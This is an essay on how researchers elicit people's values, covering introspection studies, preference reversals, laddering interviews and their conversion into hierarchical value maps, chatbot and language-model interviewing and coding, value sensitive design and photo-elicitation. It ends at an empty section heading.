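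People who have no reasons ready for a value may still be able to find some. In *The vulnerability of values to attack*, Bernard, Maio and Olson (2003) asked some people to defend equality, either by producing support for it or by refuting arguments against it, before they read a message attacking it. The message persuaded them less than it persuaded people who had prepared no defence. The experiment draws on inoculation theory, which, according to Fransen (2023), William McGuire and his colleagues developed by asking how people resist persuasion, when most researchers were studying how to persuade them.

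These participants came up with support for equality themselves, so at least some people can produce reasons for a value once they have a purpose for doing so. They may never have needed to before. They are more like the worker who wanted to stay at home, who could explain herself when someone kept asking, than like a person who doesn't know what she values. But their reasons may not be the ones that led them to value equality in the first place, since a person can write a good defence of a value that she absorbed from her parents without any argument.

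### When a changed answer is a better one

If a person's answer changes after she thinks about her reasons, she may never have had a stable value, or she may have learned something about what she values. For example, someone who rates obedience highly, tries to explain why and then lowers her rating may have discovered that she only ever meant politeness. Which explanation is right affects how to collect data, because a quick answer is best if thinking distorts people's answers, but if thinking improves them, a quick answer may be one the person would later correct.

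A changed answer alone does not show whether analysing reasons helped people learn what they value or disrupted their ability to state it. To tell, researchers also need to check whether the new answer is a better predictor of what the person thinks and does than the old one. Maio and Olson ran a test of this kind in their third experiment. After people had analysed their reasons, their value ratings predicted their related attitudes less well than before, but only among high self-monitors, who adjust their behaviour to fit the people around them. For high self-monitors, this looks more like disruption than learning. For everyone else, the analysis changed the ratings but did not make them worse at predicting attitudes.

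Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993) suggest why this disruption might happen. People often struggle to explain why they feel as they do, so when asked for reasons, they may offer whatever sounds plausible and is easy to say, then change their opinion to match. The resident who gives "privacy" as her reason for refusing the camera might end up believing it, even if she first refused for another reason. In an earlier study, *Thinking Too Much*, students who had analysed their reasons were less likely than a control group to register for highly rated university courses. The researchers allowed that introspection might still help people whose original preferences were poor.

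Other experiments have found benefits from introspection. *When Does Introspection Bear Fruit?* (Hixon and Swann, 1993) found that giving people time to reflect on themselves brought their self-ratings closer to their friends' views of them. The effect depended on what people thought about and for how long. This result shows that introspection doesn't always make people worse at describing themselves. It doesn't show that reflection gives people better access to their values, because the participants were judging their own characters.

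Some philosophers would object to the test itself. In *The Epistemic Benefits of Reason Giving*, Bortolotti contrasts the psychological evidence with the view, associated with Richard Moran, that people gain authority over their attitudes by forming or defending them on the basis of their best reasons. On that view, a woman who decides after careful thought that equality matters more than she had supposed is making up her mind, not misreporting an older attitude, and the new answer is hers even if it predicts her past behaviour badly. This view is attractive for a value that someone has thought through, but much less so for a reason she invented in thirty seconds because a form required one. It also gives a developer no way to tell the two apart in the data.

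### Preferences that depend on the question

Some decision researchers argue that people often have no definite preference until somebody asks. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein made this case in a 1980 chapter, later reprinted as *Knowing What You Want* (1988), which challenged many researchers' assumption that careful questions bring out people's reasonably well-defined opinions. They argued that when people don't know what they want, the questions can shape the values they express by confusing them, hinting at a correct answer, or making their views look clearer and more extreme than they are. Slovic's *The Construction of Preference* reviews the evidence, largely *preference reversals*, in which people rank the same options in opposite orders when asked in two supposedly equivalent ways.

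The best-known experiment took place on the floor of a Las Vegas casino. Players considered two bets, with chips worth 25 cents each. The safer bet gave them an 11 in 12 chance of winning 12 chips and a 1 in 12 chance of losing 24. The long shot gave them a 2 in 12 chance of winning 79 chips and a 10 in 12 chance of losing 5. Both are worth 9 chips on average:

$$\frac{11}{12} \times 12 - \frac{1}{12} \times 24 = 9 \qquad\qquad \frac{2}{12} \times 79 - \frac{10}{12} \times 5 = 9$$

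When players had to choose between the two bets, they picked each about equally often. When the experimenters asked for the lowest price they would accept to sell each bet, players priced the long shot higher about 88% of the time. Even among players who had chosen the safer bet, 87% priced the long shot higher.

This can cost people money. Suppose a player prefers the safer of two bets but prices it at 10 chips and the long shot at 14, and will buy or sell at those prices. An experimenter can sell her the long shot for 14 chips, let her swap it for the safer bet, and then buy that back for 10. She has lost 4 chips without playing either bet, and if she sticks to her answers, the experimenter can do it again. Slovic reports that experimenters turned some people into "money pumps" this way.

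The economists David Grether and Charles Plott tried to eliminate the effect by designing experiments around thirteen possible objections, including the worry that people behave oddly in front of psychologists, but they still found reversals. Later researchers did eliminate them, in markets where people traded repeatedly, got feedback and paid heavily for inconsistency. Annotators rarely receive comparable correction. The market results also show only that people can learn to answer consistently, not that they had a consistent answer before the experiment.

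Amos Tversky, Slovic and Daniel Kahneman identified the causes of these reversals by adding a sum of money between the two prices, say 12 chips in the player's case. If she prefers the long shot to 12 chips, and 12 chips to the safer bet, her preferences are circular, because she also prefers the safer bet to the long shot. If she prefers 12 chips to either bet, she has overpriced the long shot, because she asked for 14 chips for a bet she would give up for 12. Circular preferences accounted for only 10% of the reversals, while overpricing of the long shot accounted for nearly two-thirds.

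The likely reason is that a question about prices draws attention to money. People seem to start from the 79 chips they could win and adjust downwards, but not far enough. When the researchers replaced cash prizes with things like dinner for two or a week of free films, reversals fell from 41% to 24%.

Reversals like those seen with gambling chips also occur when more is at stake. Tversky, Shmuel Sattath and Slovic described two road-safety programmes, one of which saved more lives at a higher cost per life. When people chose between them, 67% picked the one that saved more lives. Other people saw the same problem with one number missing, and filled in the figure that would make the programmes equally good. If someone gave the programme that saved more lives a cost below its actual cost of $55 million, the researchers could infer that she would reject it at the actual cost. By this method,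 only 4% favoured it. In a different experiment, people tended to choose cleaner air over a better computer but put a higher price on the computer, and 41% showed this reversal.

Slovic's explanation is that people choose the option that is better on whichever attribute seems most important, because that gives them a good reason for their choice. "It saves more lives" is easy to defend, while working out how much money a life is worth is difficult and unpleasant. Annotators also make choices when they compare chatbot answers for RLHF. If the same thing happens there, they will give more weight to the quality they can most easily justify when they compare answers than when they rate them.

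People may still have stable values underneath these inconsistencies. *Expression Theory and the measurement of apparently labile values* (1989) argues that some inconsistencies arise when people translate an inner experience onto different response scales. In *Utility invariance despite labile preferences*, Mellers, Weber and colleagues studied cases where people chose one apartment but rated another as more attractive. The same underlying utilities could explain both answers if people changed their strategy or weighted the attributes differently in the two tasks. A reversal may therefore come from the answer format, even when someone knows what she likes.

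This is of limited help, though, because if the weights change with the task, a person's liking for a short commute and for a large kitchen may both be stable while the amount of kitchen space she would give up for a shorter commute is not. The nursing-home resident's carers need to know this kind of trade-off, between her privacy and her safety.

The claim that people construct their values is most convincing for specific preferences. Fischhoff, Lichtenstein and Slovic write in *Constructing Preferences From Labile Values* (2006) that people cannot know what they want in every situation, so they must work it out from more basic values. On this view, a resident may have valued her independence for sixty years and still have no opinion about bedroom sensors when someone first describes them to her. She has to construct an opinion, and the description may influence it.

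*Cognitive Processes in Stated Preference Methods* (Fischhoff, 2005) divides evaluation into four steps: someone has to specify the question, and the respondent has to understand its terms, derive an answer from her basic values, and express it in a form that others can use. Most experiments vary a question and look at the final answer, so an odd result could come from several of these steps. In *Learning and Recovering Additive and Multiplicative Value Functions*, John and von Winterfeldt taught people a rule for valuing diamonds, then had a decision analyst try to recover the rule with standard questions. Because the researchers knew the rule, they could trace any mismatch to the learning or the questioning. Nobody can run that check on a person's feelings about privacy, because nobody knows beforehand what the analyst should find.

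If people do have to work out what they want, it seems reasonable to help them. In *Valuing Environmental Resources*, Gregory, Lichtenstein and Slovic (1993) criticise surveys that ask people to price environmental improvements, because the task demands too much of them. They propose breaking the problem into parts and guiding people through the trade-offs, with researchers acting "not as archaeologists, carefully uncovering what is there, but as architects". However, researchers in this role have a good deal of influence over the values people state. So does an interviewer who keeps asking why something matters, particularly once the respondent has run out of answers and feels obliged to supply another.

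## Laddering: from repeated "why" questions to a table of counts

Laddering is an interview method in which the interviewer keeps asking "Why is that important to you?" until the respondent has moved from something concrete, such as the flavour of a snack, to something she values. It would quickly distinguish between the two nursing-home residents who both refuse a camera. Since the 1980s, market researchers have had a procedure for turning these conversations into numbers, so when Arzberger and colleagues mention laddering as a source of material that machines can't easily read, their description fits only the conversation itself. By following people's reasons through this procedure into a table, we can see where they are lost.

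### Where the method comes from

*Discussing Laddering Application by the Means-End Chain Theory* (Veludo-de-Oliveira, Ikeda and Campomar, 2006) traces laddering to the psychologist George Kelly. Kelly proposed in 1955 that people understand the world through a limited number of two-sided contrasts arranged in a hierarchy, and that they choose by preferring one side of a contrast to the other. To find someone's contrasts, he suggested showing them three things and asking how two are alike and differ from the third.

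Kelly's student Dennis Hinkle wanted to reach the contrasts higher up the hierarchy, so in his 1965 doctoral dissertation he asked what a change in one contrast would imply for the others. The dissertation was never published, but Bannister and Mair discussed it at length in a 1968 book and gave the technique its name.

Veludo-de-Oliveira and colleagues illustrate the procedure with an imaginary person comparing three colleges. He says two are academic and the third is market-oriented, and he prefers the academic kind. When the interviewer asks why, he says academic colleges train researchers and professors, who spread knowledge through society, and he ends by talking about a social legacy. The interview stops when he can no longer explain his preference.

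Jonathan Gutman adapted the method for consumer research in 1982. His *means-end chain* links a product's attributes to the consequences of using it, and those consequences to personal values. Gutman assumed that values play a dominant part in people's choices, and that people learn from experience which products serve them.

### The interview

Most later studies follow the instructions in *Laddering Theory, Method, Analysis, and Interpretation* (Reynolds and Gutman, 1988). The interviewer starts by collecting distinctions between products. She can use Kelly's groups of three, or ask why the respondent likes their favourite brand better than their second favourite. People can usually name only ten or twelve distinctions for a type of product, and the interviewer pursues those that she or the respondent considers important. For each one, she asks which side the respondent prefers, why that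 matters, and then why that answer matters.

One woman in a study of salty snacks gave this ladder:

flavoured chip → strong taste → eat less → don't get fat → better figure → self-esteem

The first two steps are attributes, the next three are consequences, and the last is a value. A survey of preferences would have recorded that she likes strong flavours, but not that she likes them because they help her stop eating.

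Asking "why" about a distinction doesn't always lead to a deeper answer. When Gutman, Reynolds and a colleague studied fast-food restaurants, people named obvious differences, such as hamburgers versus chicken, but couldn't connect them to anything personal. The researchers then asked them to compare the restaurants for a particular occasion. For example, a mother might imagine stopping for lunch with her young children on the way home from shopping. Pommeranz and colleagues later recommended much the same approach to designers.

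Reynolds and Gutman describe two basic problems in laddering interviews. The first is that the respondent often doesn't know the answer, because she has never thought about why the thing matters to her. The interviewer can then ask what would happen if it were absent. In one of their example interviews, a man likes a full-bodied wine cooler (a sweetened, fizzy wine drink) when he gets home from work, but can say only that he enjoys it. The interviewer asks what he would drink instead. He says he would drink light beer, but once he starts on beer he finds it hard to stop, and then he falls asleep before he can talk to his wife. His ladder ends in a good family life. The interviewer can also return to a specific occasion, ask why the person doesn't do the opposite, or ask how her habits have changed over the years.

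The other problem is that the topic becomes too sensitive, because the questions get more personal as the interview moves up the ladder. People may fall silent, talk around the issue or start criticising the interview. The interviewer can ask how other people might feel, or make a note and return to the subject later. She can also tell the respondent something personal about herself to put them at ease. Reynolds and Gutman call this the most dangerous option and mention that interviewers typically invent the personal fact.

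These techniques get people talking, but it is harder to know whether they bring out the reasons people had all along. In another of the example interviews, the respondent says carbonation has no benefit and he has no particular reason for liking it. The interviewer stays silent. The respondent then says carbonation makes the drink crisp and refreshing, which is good after mowing the lawn and feels like a reward for finishing a chore. The ladder ends in "accomplishment", a word he never used. Perhaps the silence gave him time to find his real reason, or perhaps he just wanted to end the silence. Wilson and colleagues' experiments, in which people offered whatever explanation sounded plausible, suggest we shouldn't rule out the second possibility.

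A third interview contains a different error. The respondent can't explain why he drinks wine coolers at parties, so the interviewer asks why his friends serve them. He says they want to impress people and that it's probably related to their self-esteem. The summary ladder ends in "self-esteem" but doesn't show that he was talking about his friends' self-esteem.

Veludo-de-Oliveira and colleagues report Grunert and Grunert's argument that people who know little about a product may invent connections because the interviewer keeps asking why, while people who know a lot may struggle to fit their knowledge into a single chain of answers. Interviews that start from the distinctions people mention also miss the ones they forget, although Reynolds and Gutman recommend collecting distinctions in at least two ways to reduce that risk.

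### Turning ladders into counts

Reynolds and Gutman explain the analysis with made-up data, one ladder for each of 67 imaginary wine-cooler drinkers. Analysts first sort everything people said into a short list of codes. The example has 23 codes: seven attributes, twelve consequences and four values (accomplishment, family, belonging and self-esteem).

Most of the detail is lost at this step. A single code, "avoid negatives of alcohol", covers not getting too drunk, not getting too tired, not going numb and not saying dumb things. Reynolds and Gutman explain that if each of these had its own code, none would be common enough to appear in the final diagram. They acknowledge that overly broad codes lose too much meaning. But if the codes are too narrow, no two people will seem to have said the same thing, so there will be nothing to count.

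Each ladder is now a row of numbers. For example, the row 1, 10, 12, 16, 20 stands for carbonation, refreshing, thirst-quenching, reward and accomplishment. A computer can read the row easily, and it still represents one person's answers.

The analysts then break the rows into pairs. A five-step ladder contains four direct links, between neighbouring steps, and six indirect ones, such as the link from carbonation to reward. The *implication matrix* is a table of how many times each element leads to every other element. In the example, carbonation leads directly to refreshing ten times. It leads to thirst-quenching four times directly and six times indirectly, which Reynolds and Gutman write as 4.06.

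The last step is to draw a *hierarchical value map*, a diagram with attributes at the bottom and values at the top. The analyst picks a cutoff, here 4, and joins the links that reach it into chains, trying to keep lines from crossing. This takes some judgement. For example, a fancy label leads to "more feminine" twice directly and twice indirectly, so Reynolds and Gutman add the two counts and draw the line. They say that drawing a map takes considerable ingenuity. Their map covers 94.5% of all the direct and indirect links in the 67 ladders.

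Reynolds and Gutman write that with 50 respondents and 125 ladders, a cutoff of 4 typically keeps as many as two-thirds of the links, so at least a third are left off the map. According to Veludo-de-Oliveira and colleagues, critics also object that there is no statistical rule for choosing the cutoff.

### Chains that nobody gave

A map can also show a chain that no single ladder contains. Reynolds and Gutman's first chain runs from carbonation through refreshing, thirst-quenching, reward and impressing others to belonging. Its five links have direct counts of 10, 10, 14, 11 and 10, all far above the cutoff, but none of the 67 ladders contains both carbonation and belonging.

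The counts for "crisp" show the same thing in reverse. On the map, crisp sits beside carbonation at the bottom of the same path, which leads up to accomplishment, belonging and self-esteem. These are the values that the ladders starting from each attribute actually reached:

| Starting point | Accomplishment | Self-esteem | Belonging | Family |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carbonation | 6 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
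| Crisp | 0 | 0 | 7 | 0 |

The map therefore gives the same values to two groups of drinkers who have none in common, because both groups' ladders pass through the same middle steps, such as thirst-quenching and reward. Once the analysts have split the ladders into pairs, a link from reward to impressing others looks the same whoever made it, so a chain on the map can start with one person's reasons and end with another's.

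The 94.5% figure measures how many of the respondents' links are on the map, so it can't show whether any respondent gave a particular chain. The problem is visible in the implication matrix, which shows no direct or indirect link between crisp and self-esteem. Reynolds and Gutman point out this case themselves and call it an artefact of the way the map is drawn. They recommend checking the indirect links before trusting a chain, but someone who sees only the finished map can't do that.

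The problem also occurs in real data. *Using vs. Purchasing Industrial Robots* (2024), a study based on interviews in German, acknowledges that perhaps no single respondent described any of its chains from beginning to end, though respondents mentioned each link at least three times. The researchers also merged some codes before drawing the maps, which reduced 14 values to 11 and 22 practical consequences to 15. Veludo-de-Oliveira and colleagues describe the same fault in Laddermap, a program that builds the matrix and the map automatically, and advise researchers to interview people who resemble one another. That makes false chains less likely, but it is an odd restriction if the aim is to find out how people's values differ.

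This may not matter much to an advertiser. Reynolds and Gutman wanted to help companies choose a message for a whole market, and they even treat a weak link in the map, between less alcohol and belonging, as an opportunity for a campaign to strengthen it. It matters more for a system that has to act for one person. If the system knew only that she likes crisp drinks, it might conclude from the map that she wants to feel better about herself.

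A developer can use the rows of codes instead of the map. The rows are just as machine-readable, and they keep each person's reasons together. *How Do Software Professionals Evaluate AI-Generated Code?* (2026) is a plan for a laddering study in which respondents will also rank their own chains by relevance, which produces a ranking with the reasons still attached. The rows still lack what the coding removed, so it would also make sense to keep the transcripts.

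### Whether asking "why" creates the ladder

Laddering has two styles. In *soft* laddering, the respondent talks fairly freely and the researcher reconstructs the ladders afterwards. In *hard* laddering, the respondent completes one ladder at a time, with each answer more abstract than the last, so it works in writing as well as in conversation. On a typical form, she names an attribute, then writes why it matters, then why that matters.

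A more rigid method, the association pattern technique, replaces the respondent's own words with a grid. The grid might list attributes along one side and consequences along the other, and the respondent marks which attributes lead to which consequences. Researchers can give the grid to a large sample and don't have to code any answers. But they have to decide what to list beforehand, so a reason they haven't thought of can't appear in the results. As with Bond and colleagues' master lists, respondents may also tick a connection only because it sounds reasonable.

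All these methods assume that reasons run in one direction, from means to ends. Van Rekom and Wierenga (2002), in *Means-End Relations*, suspected that the question creates this direction. If someone says that her appearance matters because of her self-esteem, the interviewer asks why self-esteem matters, but not whether it also helps her to look good. Other researchers who studied people's reasons for losing weight found almost as many links from self-esteem to appearance as from appearance to self-esteem, even though laddering makes it difficult to give both links.

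Van Rekom and Wierenga tested the idea by asking about both directions. They interviewed 20 Dutch students about potential employers and picked the eleven goals that came up most often as ends, such as personal development, satisfaction and feeling fine. They then sent other students a grid of all 55 pairs of goals in both directions, and 136 completed it. Across the pairs, the number of students who said that one goal led to another had a correlation of 0.28 with the number who said the reverse. In a separate analysis of each student's answers, the odds of saying that B leads to A were on average about 3.3 times as high if the student also said that A leads to B.

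Because some students may simply agree with everything, the second analysis accounts for how often each student said yes and how often she used each goal as a means or an end. The students varied a lot, however. About 56% leaned towards two-way links, while 36% leaned towards the one-way links that the theory predicts. The study also included only goals near the top of the ladder. Goals such as satisfaction and personal development may well support each other, but the link from a fancy label to self-esteem runs only one way.

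Phillips and Reynolds defend the hierarchy in *A hard look at hard laddering* (2009). They compared published studies that had tested it with hard and soft laddering and had reached conflicting conclusions. They reclassified the codes, reanalysed the data, and attributed the conflict to studies that broke the method's basic assumptions. Reynolds helped develop the method, so he isn't a neutral judge, though he and Phillips say that both kinds of laddering need more validation. But if reclassifying the codes can change whether a hierarchy appears, the hierarchy depends partly on the analyst.

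This matters for anyone who wants to use the top of a ladder to label what a person values. *How Do Software Professionals Evaluate AI-Generated Code?* says that a value has been reached when the interviewer notices that the "why" questions have come to an end, and adds that "goal" is sometimes a better word for it. If two reasons near the top can each be given for the other, which one becomes the label may depend on where the interview started and when the respondent got tired. The links between reasons are probably safer to use than any single reason's position.

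### What an interview costs

Reynolds and Gutman say a typical laddering interview takes 60 to 75 minutes. About three-quarters of respondents produce two or three ladders, and the rest can't get beyond one. At 60 to 75 minutes each, the 50 interviews behind a set of 125 ladders take between 50 and 63 hours. The interviews in *Using vs. Purchasing Industrial Robots* were shorter, at 25 to 40 minutes. The design methods guide in Aalto University's *Contextual Laddering* also gives 60 to 75 minutes, and lists the need for a skilled interviewer and the difficulty of the analysis as further weaknesses.

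Rietz (2021), in *Designing AI-Based Systems for Qualitative Data Collection and Analysis*, reviewed laddering studies in information systems. Studies before 2014 averaged 32 participants and 53 minutes per interview, while later studies averaged 45 participants and 35 minutes. Total interview time therefore stayed about the same, at a little under 30 hours per study, but researchers interviewed more people for less time each.

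Coding the answers adds to this work. CGIAR's *User Guide to Means-End Chain Analysis*, from an agricultural research organisation, says that analysing the data by hand is time-consuming and that the makers of some of the specialised programs no longer support them. The guide offers a spreadsheet tool as a replacement, but it mainly helps with the implication matrix, and someone still has to read the answers and decide what they mean.

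### Letting a machine ask the questions

Automation could save time in asking the "why" questions or in turning the answers into a table of counts, but success at one is little evidence of success at the other. Most work on automation so far has focused on asking the questions.

Rietz built a chatbot called Ladderbot before language models could hold a fluent conversation. It chose from 29 prepared questions according to fixed rules. After one to three "why" questions it moved on to Reynolds and Gutman's techniques, for instance by asking what the person would do if the thing didn't exist. Rietz compared it with two written surveys, one of which also showed people a diagram of their answers, as the chatbot did. In all three versions people named three smartphone functions that they often used and explained why these mattered. The analysis covered 256 people, mostly German students, 85 of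 whom used the chatbot. The study took one week, so a machine can clearly reach far more people than an interviewer can. (The open questions may have put some of them off, since 29% of those who started didn't finish.)

KIT's *New Publication in IJHCS* (2022), an announcement from Rietz's university of a later paper on Ladderbot, reports that people gave the chatbot twice as many answers as they gave the surveys, and that these were about 30% longer. The design probably explains part of the difference in number, because volunteering an answer takes more effort than replying to another question. The surveys required three answers for each function and allowed three more, whereas the chatbot kept asking until it ran out of techniques or the person typed "stop".

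The written surveys more reliably produced ladders that ended in values than the chatbot interviews did. Rietz explains that the chatbot interviews were less structured so that they could also cover the drawbacks of smartphones. Some of the difference may also come from the coders, since two people coded the survey answers and a third coded the chatbot interviews.

More talk doesn't always lead to a value. An example on the software page for *LadderBot*, a prototype of the same system, starts with browsing the web, moves to stock-market information and continuous updates, and ends with "Distraction" and "Easy access". The example labels both as values, although they aren't values in Schwartz's sense.

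Language models can respond to what a person has just said instead of choosing a response from a list. *LadderTeam* (Aithal, Kotz and Mitchell, 2026) describes an earlier system, LadderChat, which used a language model to conduct laddering interviews about smartwatches. The paper's own system uses two models to interview people about problems with software. One asks the questions, and the other judges each exchange and can suggest a different approach.

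Aithal and colleagues tested it in 216 simulated interviews, with scripts supplying the answers of either a reluctant or a terse respondent. The script repeated itself if a question was too generic and moved on only if the question built on the previous answer. Four models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, served as interviewers. The system judged that 99.1% of the interviews reached a natural end, but only 81.0% obtained the final answer in the script (86.1% with the reluctant respondent and 75.9% with the terse one).

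The system, then, treated about 40 unfinished interviews as complete, usually because it accepted a short, intermediate answer as the last one. With the terse script, for instance, GPT-5.5 finished in four turns when it used a method based on asking "why" five times. This was the best possible efficiency score, but GPT-5.5 missed the scripted answer in three of the nine interviews. A human interviewer can make the same mistake, and outside a simulation there is no script to check against.

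The simulation tests questioning well because the researchers knew the right answer, as John and von Winterfeldt did when they taught people a rule for valuing diamonds. It doesn't show what the system would draw out of real people, and only one real person took part, in a preliminary trial. *LadderTeam* uses "value" to mean a concrete requirement that a software team can act on, such as adding height and weight to a table of patients, so its ladders lead away from values in Schwartz's sense.

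Evidence from real respondents comes from interviews that resemble laddering. *AI Conversational Interviewing* (2025), a small study, randomly assigned university students to an AI or a human interviewer, with the same questions about politics, and found that the data were of comparable quality. In *Chatbots for Data Collection in Surveys*, Jacobsen, Cox and colleagues (2025) had 64 people answer a chatbot that used four kinds of follow-up question, including requests for an explanation. The follow-ups helped produce good answers, and different kinds worked best at different stages of a design project. These studies make it plausible that a language model could conduct a decent laddering interview, but neither tested whether it would reach the same values as a trained interviewer.

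### Letting a machine code the answers

Ladderbot conducted the 256 interviews, but people did all the coding. They revised an existing codebook together after reading a sample of the interviews, then coded the full set. They ended up with seven attributes, 24 consequences and twelve values. Having so many respondents also let Rietz set a high cutoff, which is 12 in the fullest maps in the dissertation. Researchers tend to raise the cutoff as samples grow to keep the map readable, so a larger sample doesn't necessarily keep an unusual reason on the map.

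Language models can now do this part too. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) compared human and model coding of values in people's free-text answers. Two human coders agreed moderately (a kappa of 0.49), and a human and the model agreed slightly better on the same sample (0.55). Over the full dataset, human-model agreement was 0.51, though the human coder had already seen the model's results, which may have raised it. Nine of the ten most common values were the same in the human's and the model's coding.

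The model assigned codes more freely than the human did, so its counts were consistently higher. *Can LLMs Capture Expert Uncertainty?* (Kostina et al., 2026) found that models coding interviews for Schwartz values also assigned some values, such as security, too often. Extra codes would be a particular problem in laddering because one spurious element in the middle of a five-step ladder adds two direct links and several indirect ones to the matrix. If a model made the same mistake in four ladders, a false link would reach Reynolds and Gutman's cutoff and appear on the map as something consumers believe.

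## Fieldwork with photographs in human-computer interaction

In laddering, an interviewer starts with a product and asks why it matters. Researchers in human-computer interaction, who study how people use computers and how to design for them, more often start with a group of people whose lives a new technology will affect. They disagree about how to begin finding out what those people value. Some begin with a list of values that designers should consider, while others begin with fieldwork. The fieldwork often uses photographs, because someone who would struggle to say what she values may have plenty to say about a picture of her own street.

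### Value sensitive design

Batya Friedman and others have been developing value sensitive design since the 1990s. The method combines three kinds of investigation, and *Value Sensitive Design and Information Systems* (Friedman, Kahn and Borning, 2006) calls for designers to move back and forth between them. In a conceptual investigation, designers ask whom a technology affects, which values are at stake and what those values mean. In an empirical investigation, they study those people, for instance how they rank competing values and whether their actions match what they say. In a technical investigation, they examine how an existing system supports or hinders a value, or build one that supports it better.

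An early project dealt with cookies, the small files that websites store on a visitor's computer. Drawing on research ethics, the researchers first defined informed consent by five criteria: disclosure, comprehension, voluntariness, competence and agreement. They then checked how well two popular browsers had met these criteria between 1995 and 1999, and found that a newly installed browser still accepted every cookie without telling the user. They redesigned Mozilla, the open-source version of one of these browsers, to show each new cookie in a colour-coded sidebar. Trials during this work led them to add a sixth criterion, minimal distraction, because people who face too many requests for consent may start answering by rote.

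The evidence changed how the researchers defined the value, but they had picked informed consent before the project began. To help other designers pick, Friedman and Peter Kahn had published a list in 2003 of twelve values "with ethical import":

- accountability
- autonomy
- calmness
- environmental sustainability
- freedom from bias
- human welfare
- identity
- informed consent
- ownership and property
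- privacy
- trust
- universal usability (making everyone a successful user of information technology)

The 2006 account added courtesy and gave each value a short definition. Both versions came with a warning that the list left out many values, including friendship, kindness and humour.

Friedman and colleagues also hold that people everywhere share certain values but express them differently. Inuit families living in an igloo, without separate rooms, have conventions that give them some privacy. The more abstractly a researcher describes a value, the more universal it will probably look. But this means "people value privacy" can be true in every home and still not help a designer decide what to build for any of them.

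### Whether to begin with a list

In *Values as Lived Experience* (2009), Christopher Le Dantec, Erika Shehan Poole and Susan Wyche argued that designers who start from a list of values will overlook those not on it. They wanted fieldwork to come first, and they thought value sensitive design gave too little guidance on how to do it. That autumn, a course on the method at the University of Washington, where Friedman works, assigned the paper for a class on what the method "has just gotten wrong".

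Friedman and colleagues use an example in their 2006 account to recommend asking "why", but it also shows how a list might mislead someone. They imagine an older woman who objects to a video system in her home. She doesn't mind her family knowing that she has visitors, since they won't worry that she is alone, but she doesn't want them to know who the visitors are. Asked why, she says she might have a new friend, and that it's none of their business. Friedman and colleagues count this as privacy, and it fits their definition, which concerns control over information about oneself. But she also seems to care about being free to make a new friend at her age, and friendship isn't on the list. A designer looking for privacy would have found it and might well have stopped looking.

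The method's developers gave their fullest answer in a later book, *Value Sensitive Design* (Friedman and Hendry, 2019). They say the critics were wrong about the order of work, because a project can begin with any of the three investigations. Several have begun with fieldwork, including one with homeless young people. The 2006 account partly supports them, since it tells designers to start with a value, a technology or a setting, whichever is most central to their work. However, its practical steps are then to identify the people affected, list benefits and harms, match these to values with help from the table, and define the values from the literature, and only after that does it give advice on interviewing. I think the critics' mistake was understandable, because anyone who followed the steps in order would do a good deal of conceptual work before meeting anybody.

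Friedman and Hendry are reluctant to prescribe methods because the right choice depends on the project, but they do offer more help than before. *A Survey of Value Sensitive Design Methods* (Friedman, Hendry and Borning, 2017) covered fourteen methods, and the 2019 book covers seventeen.

Friedman and Hendry concede that any list of values will be incomplete and will favour groups who see their own values on it, and that one alternative is to let the people affected write their own. But if designers start with no list, every project has to identify and define values from scratch. In 2003 values also received little attention or money in technology projects, and Friedman and Kahn had hoped that naming some would make them a legitimate concern. Friedman and Hendry compare the problem to a debate about which human capabilities matter. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum wants a definite list in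 every country's constitution, whereas the economist Amartya Sen, on a common reading, would let each group choose for itself. Friedman and Hendry suspect that designers will have to work out this tension in practice. On the method's website, *About VSD*, its developers likewise commit to "progress (not perfection)".

A better defence of lists is that designers may have to respect some values even if the people they study don't hold them. Fieldwork can reveal what a group cares about, but the group may care too little about outsiders. Friedman and colleagues point out that designers of medical record systems often considered doctors, nurses, hospitals and insurers, but gave too little thought to the privacy of patients, who never touch the system. More fieldwork with doctors would not necessarily have helped, whereas a designer with "privacy" on a list would at least have asked whose privacy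 was at stake.

This defence doesn't depend on everyone valuing privacy. Friedman and colleagues say their claim about universal values is empirical, based on psychology and anthropology, and not philosophical. Whether patients are owed privacy is a separate, moral question. Friedman and Hendry take a position on it only in general terms, by requiring designers who work from one community's perspective to bring out its ethical side. They report that some moral philosophers find the method's idea of a value too vague, while other critics think it implies too much universality. The second group includes Alan Borning, who helped write the 2006 account.

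In experiments by Bond and colleagues, seeing sample objectives first led students to miss more of their own. If the same holds for values, designers should do their fieldwork first and then use the list to check what they have missed.

### What a picture adds to an interview

Photo-elicitation means bringing a photograph into a research interview. Harper (2002), in *Talking about pictures*, traces the name to John Collier, a photographer on a Cornell University team that studied mental health in changing Canadian communities in the 1950s. The team first used photographs because its researchers could not agree on how to categorise the quality of housing, and a photographic survey helped them settle on categories.

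They then interviewed the same families with and without photographs. The interviews with photographs were longer, more precise and less tiring for the families, and Collier thought the pictures stirred memories and released feelings. In the other interviews people rambled, made freer associations and were more influenced by their mood. Collier preferred the interviews with photographs, but in those people responded directly to what was in each picture, and someone who rambles may bring up something that no picture shows.

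Harper suggests that images reach deeper parts of consciousness because the brain regions that process them evolved earlier. This is speculative. One simpler explanation is that an interviewer with a picture doesn't need to know what to ask. The anthropologist Fadwa el Guindi, working in Latin America, showed a man slides of local rituals without specific questions in mind. He pointed to two stones on a shrine and told her they were sacred. El Guindi had often seen caretakers use such stones to pound down the earth on a new grave, so she may have taken them for ordinary tools.

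Showing people photographs doesn't always reveal what they think. Harper photographed farmers in his neighbourhood, hoping to learn how they thought about their land, their animals and their neighbours, but learned little from showing them the pictures. He came to think that his pictures looked too much like those in the farming magazines around the house. Aerial photographs worked much better because they led farmers to explain why they and their neighbours had chosen different ways of farming. Historical photographs also helped. One from about 1945 showed a threshing crew eating together, and farmers who had worked in such crews remembered the companionship. Their wives, who had cooked those meals, often disagreed, remembering a lot of preparation and little company.

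A researcher who had interviewed only the men might have labelled that picture "community". Two people looking at the same photograph can talk about quite different things, because the value is not in the photograph itself. Researchers in a Dutch study that Harper describes made use of this difference. Five neighbours from different ethnic backgrounds each toured the area with a researcher and photographed what mattered to them. The researchers interviewed them about their pictures and then had them swap sets, so an elderly white resident could see the neighbourhood as a Moroccan teenager saw it, though the two had never spoken.

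It therefore matters who chooses the pictures. The sociologist Marisol Clark-Ibáñez warned in 2004 that researchers who rely only on their own photographs may miss important parts of the lives they are studying. Participants who take their own photographs avoid this problem, but they may need permission to photograph someone, may lack the skill to convey what they mean, and can't photograph what is missing from their lives.

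### Three studies from 2009

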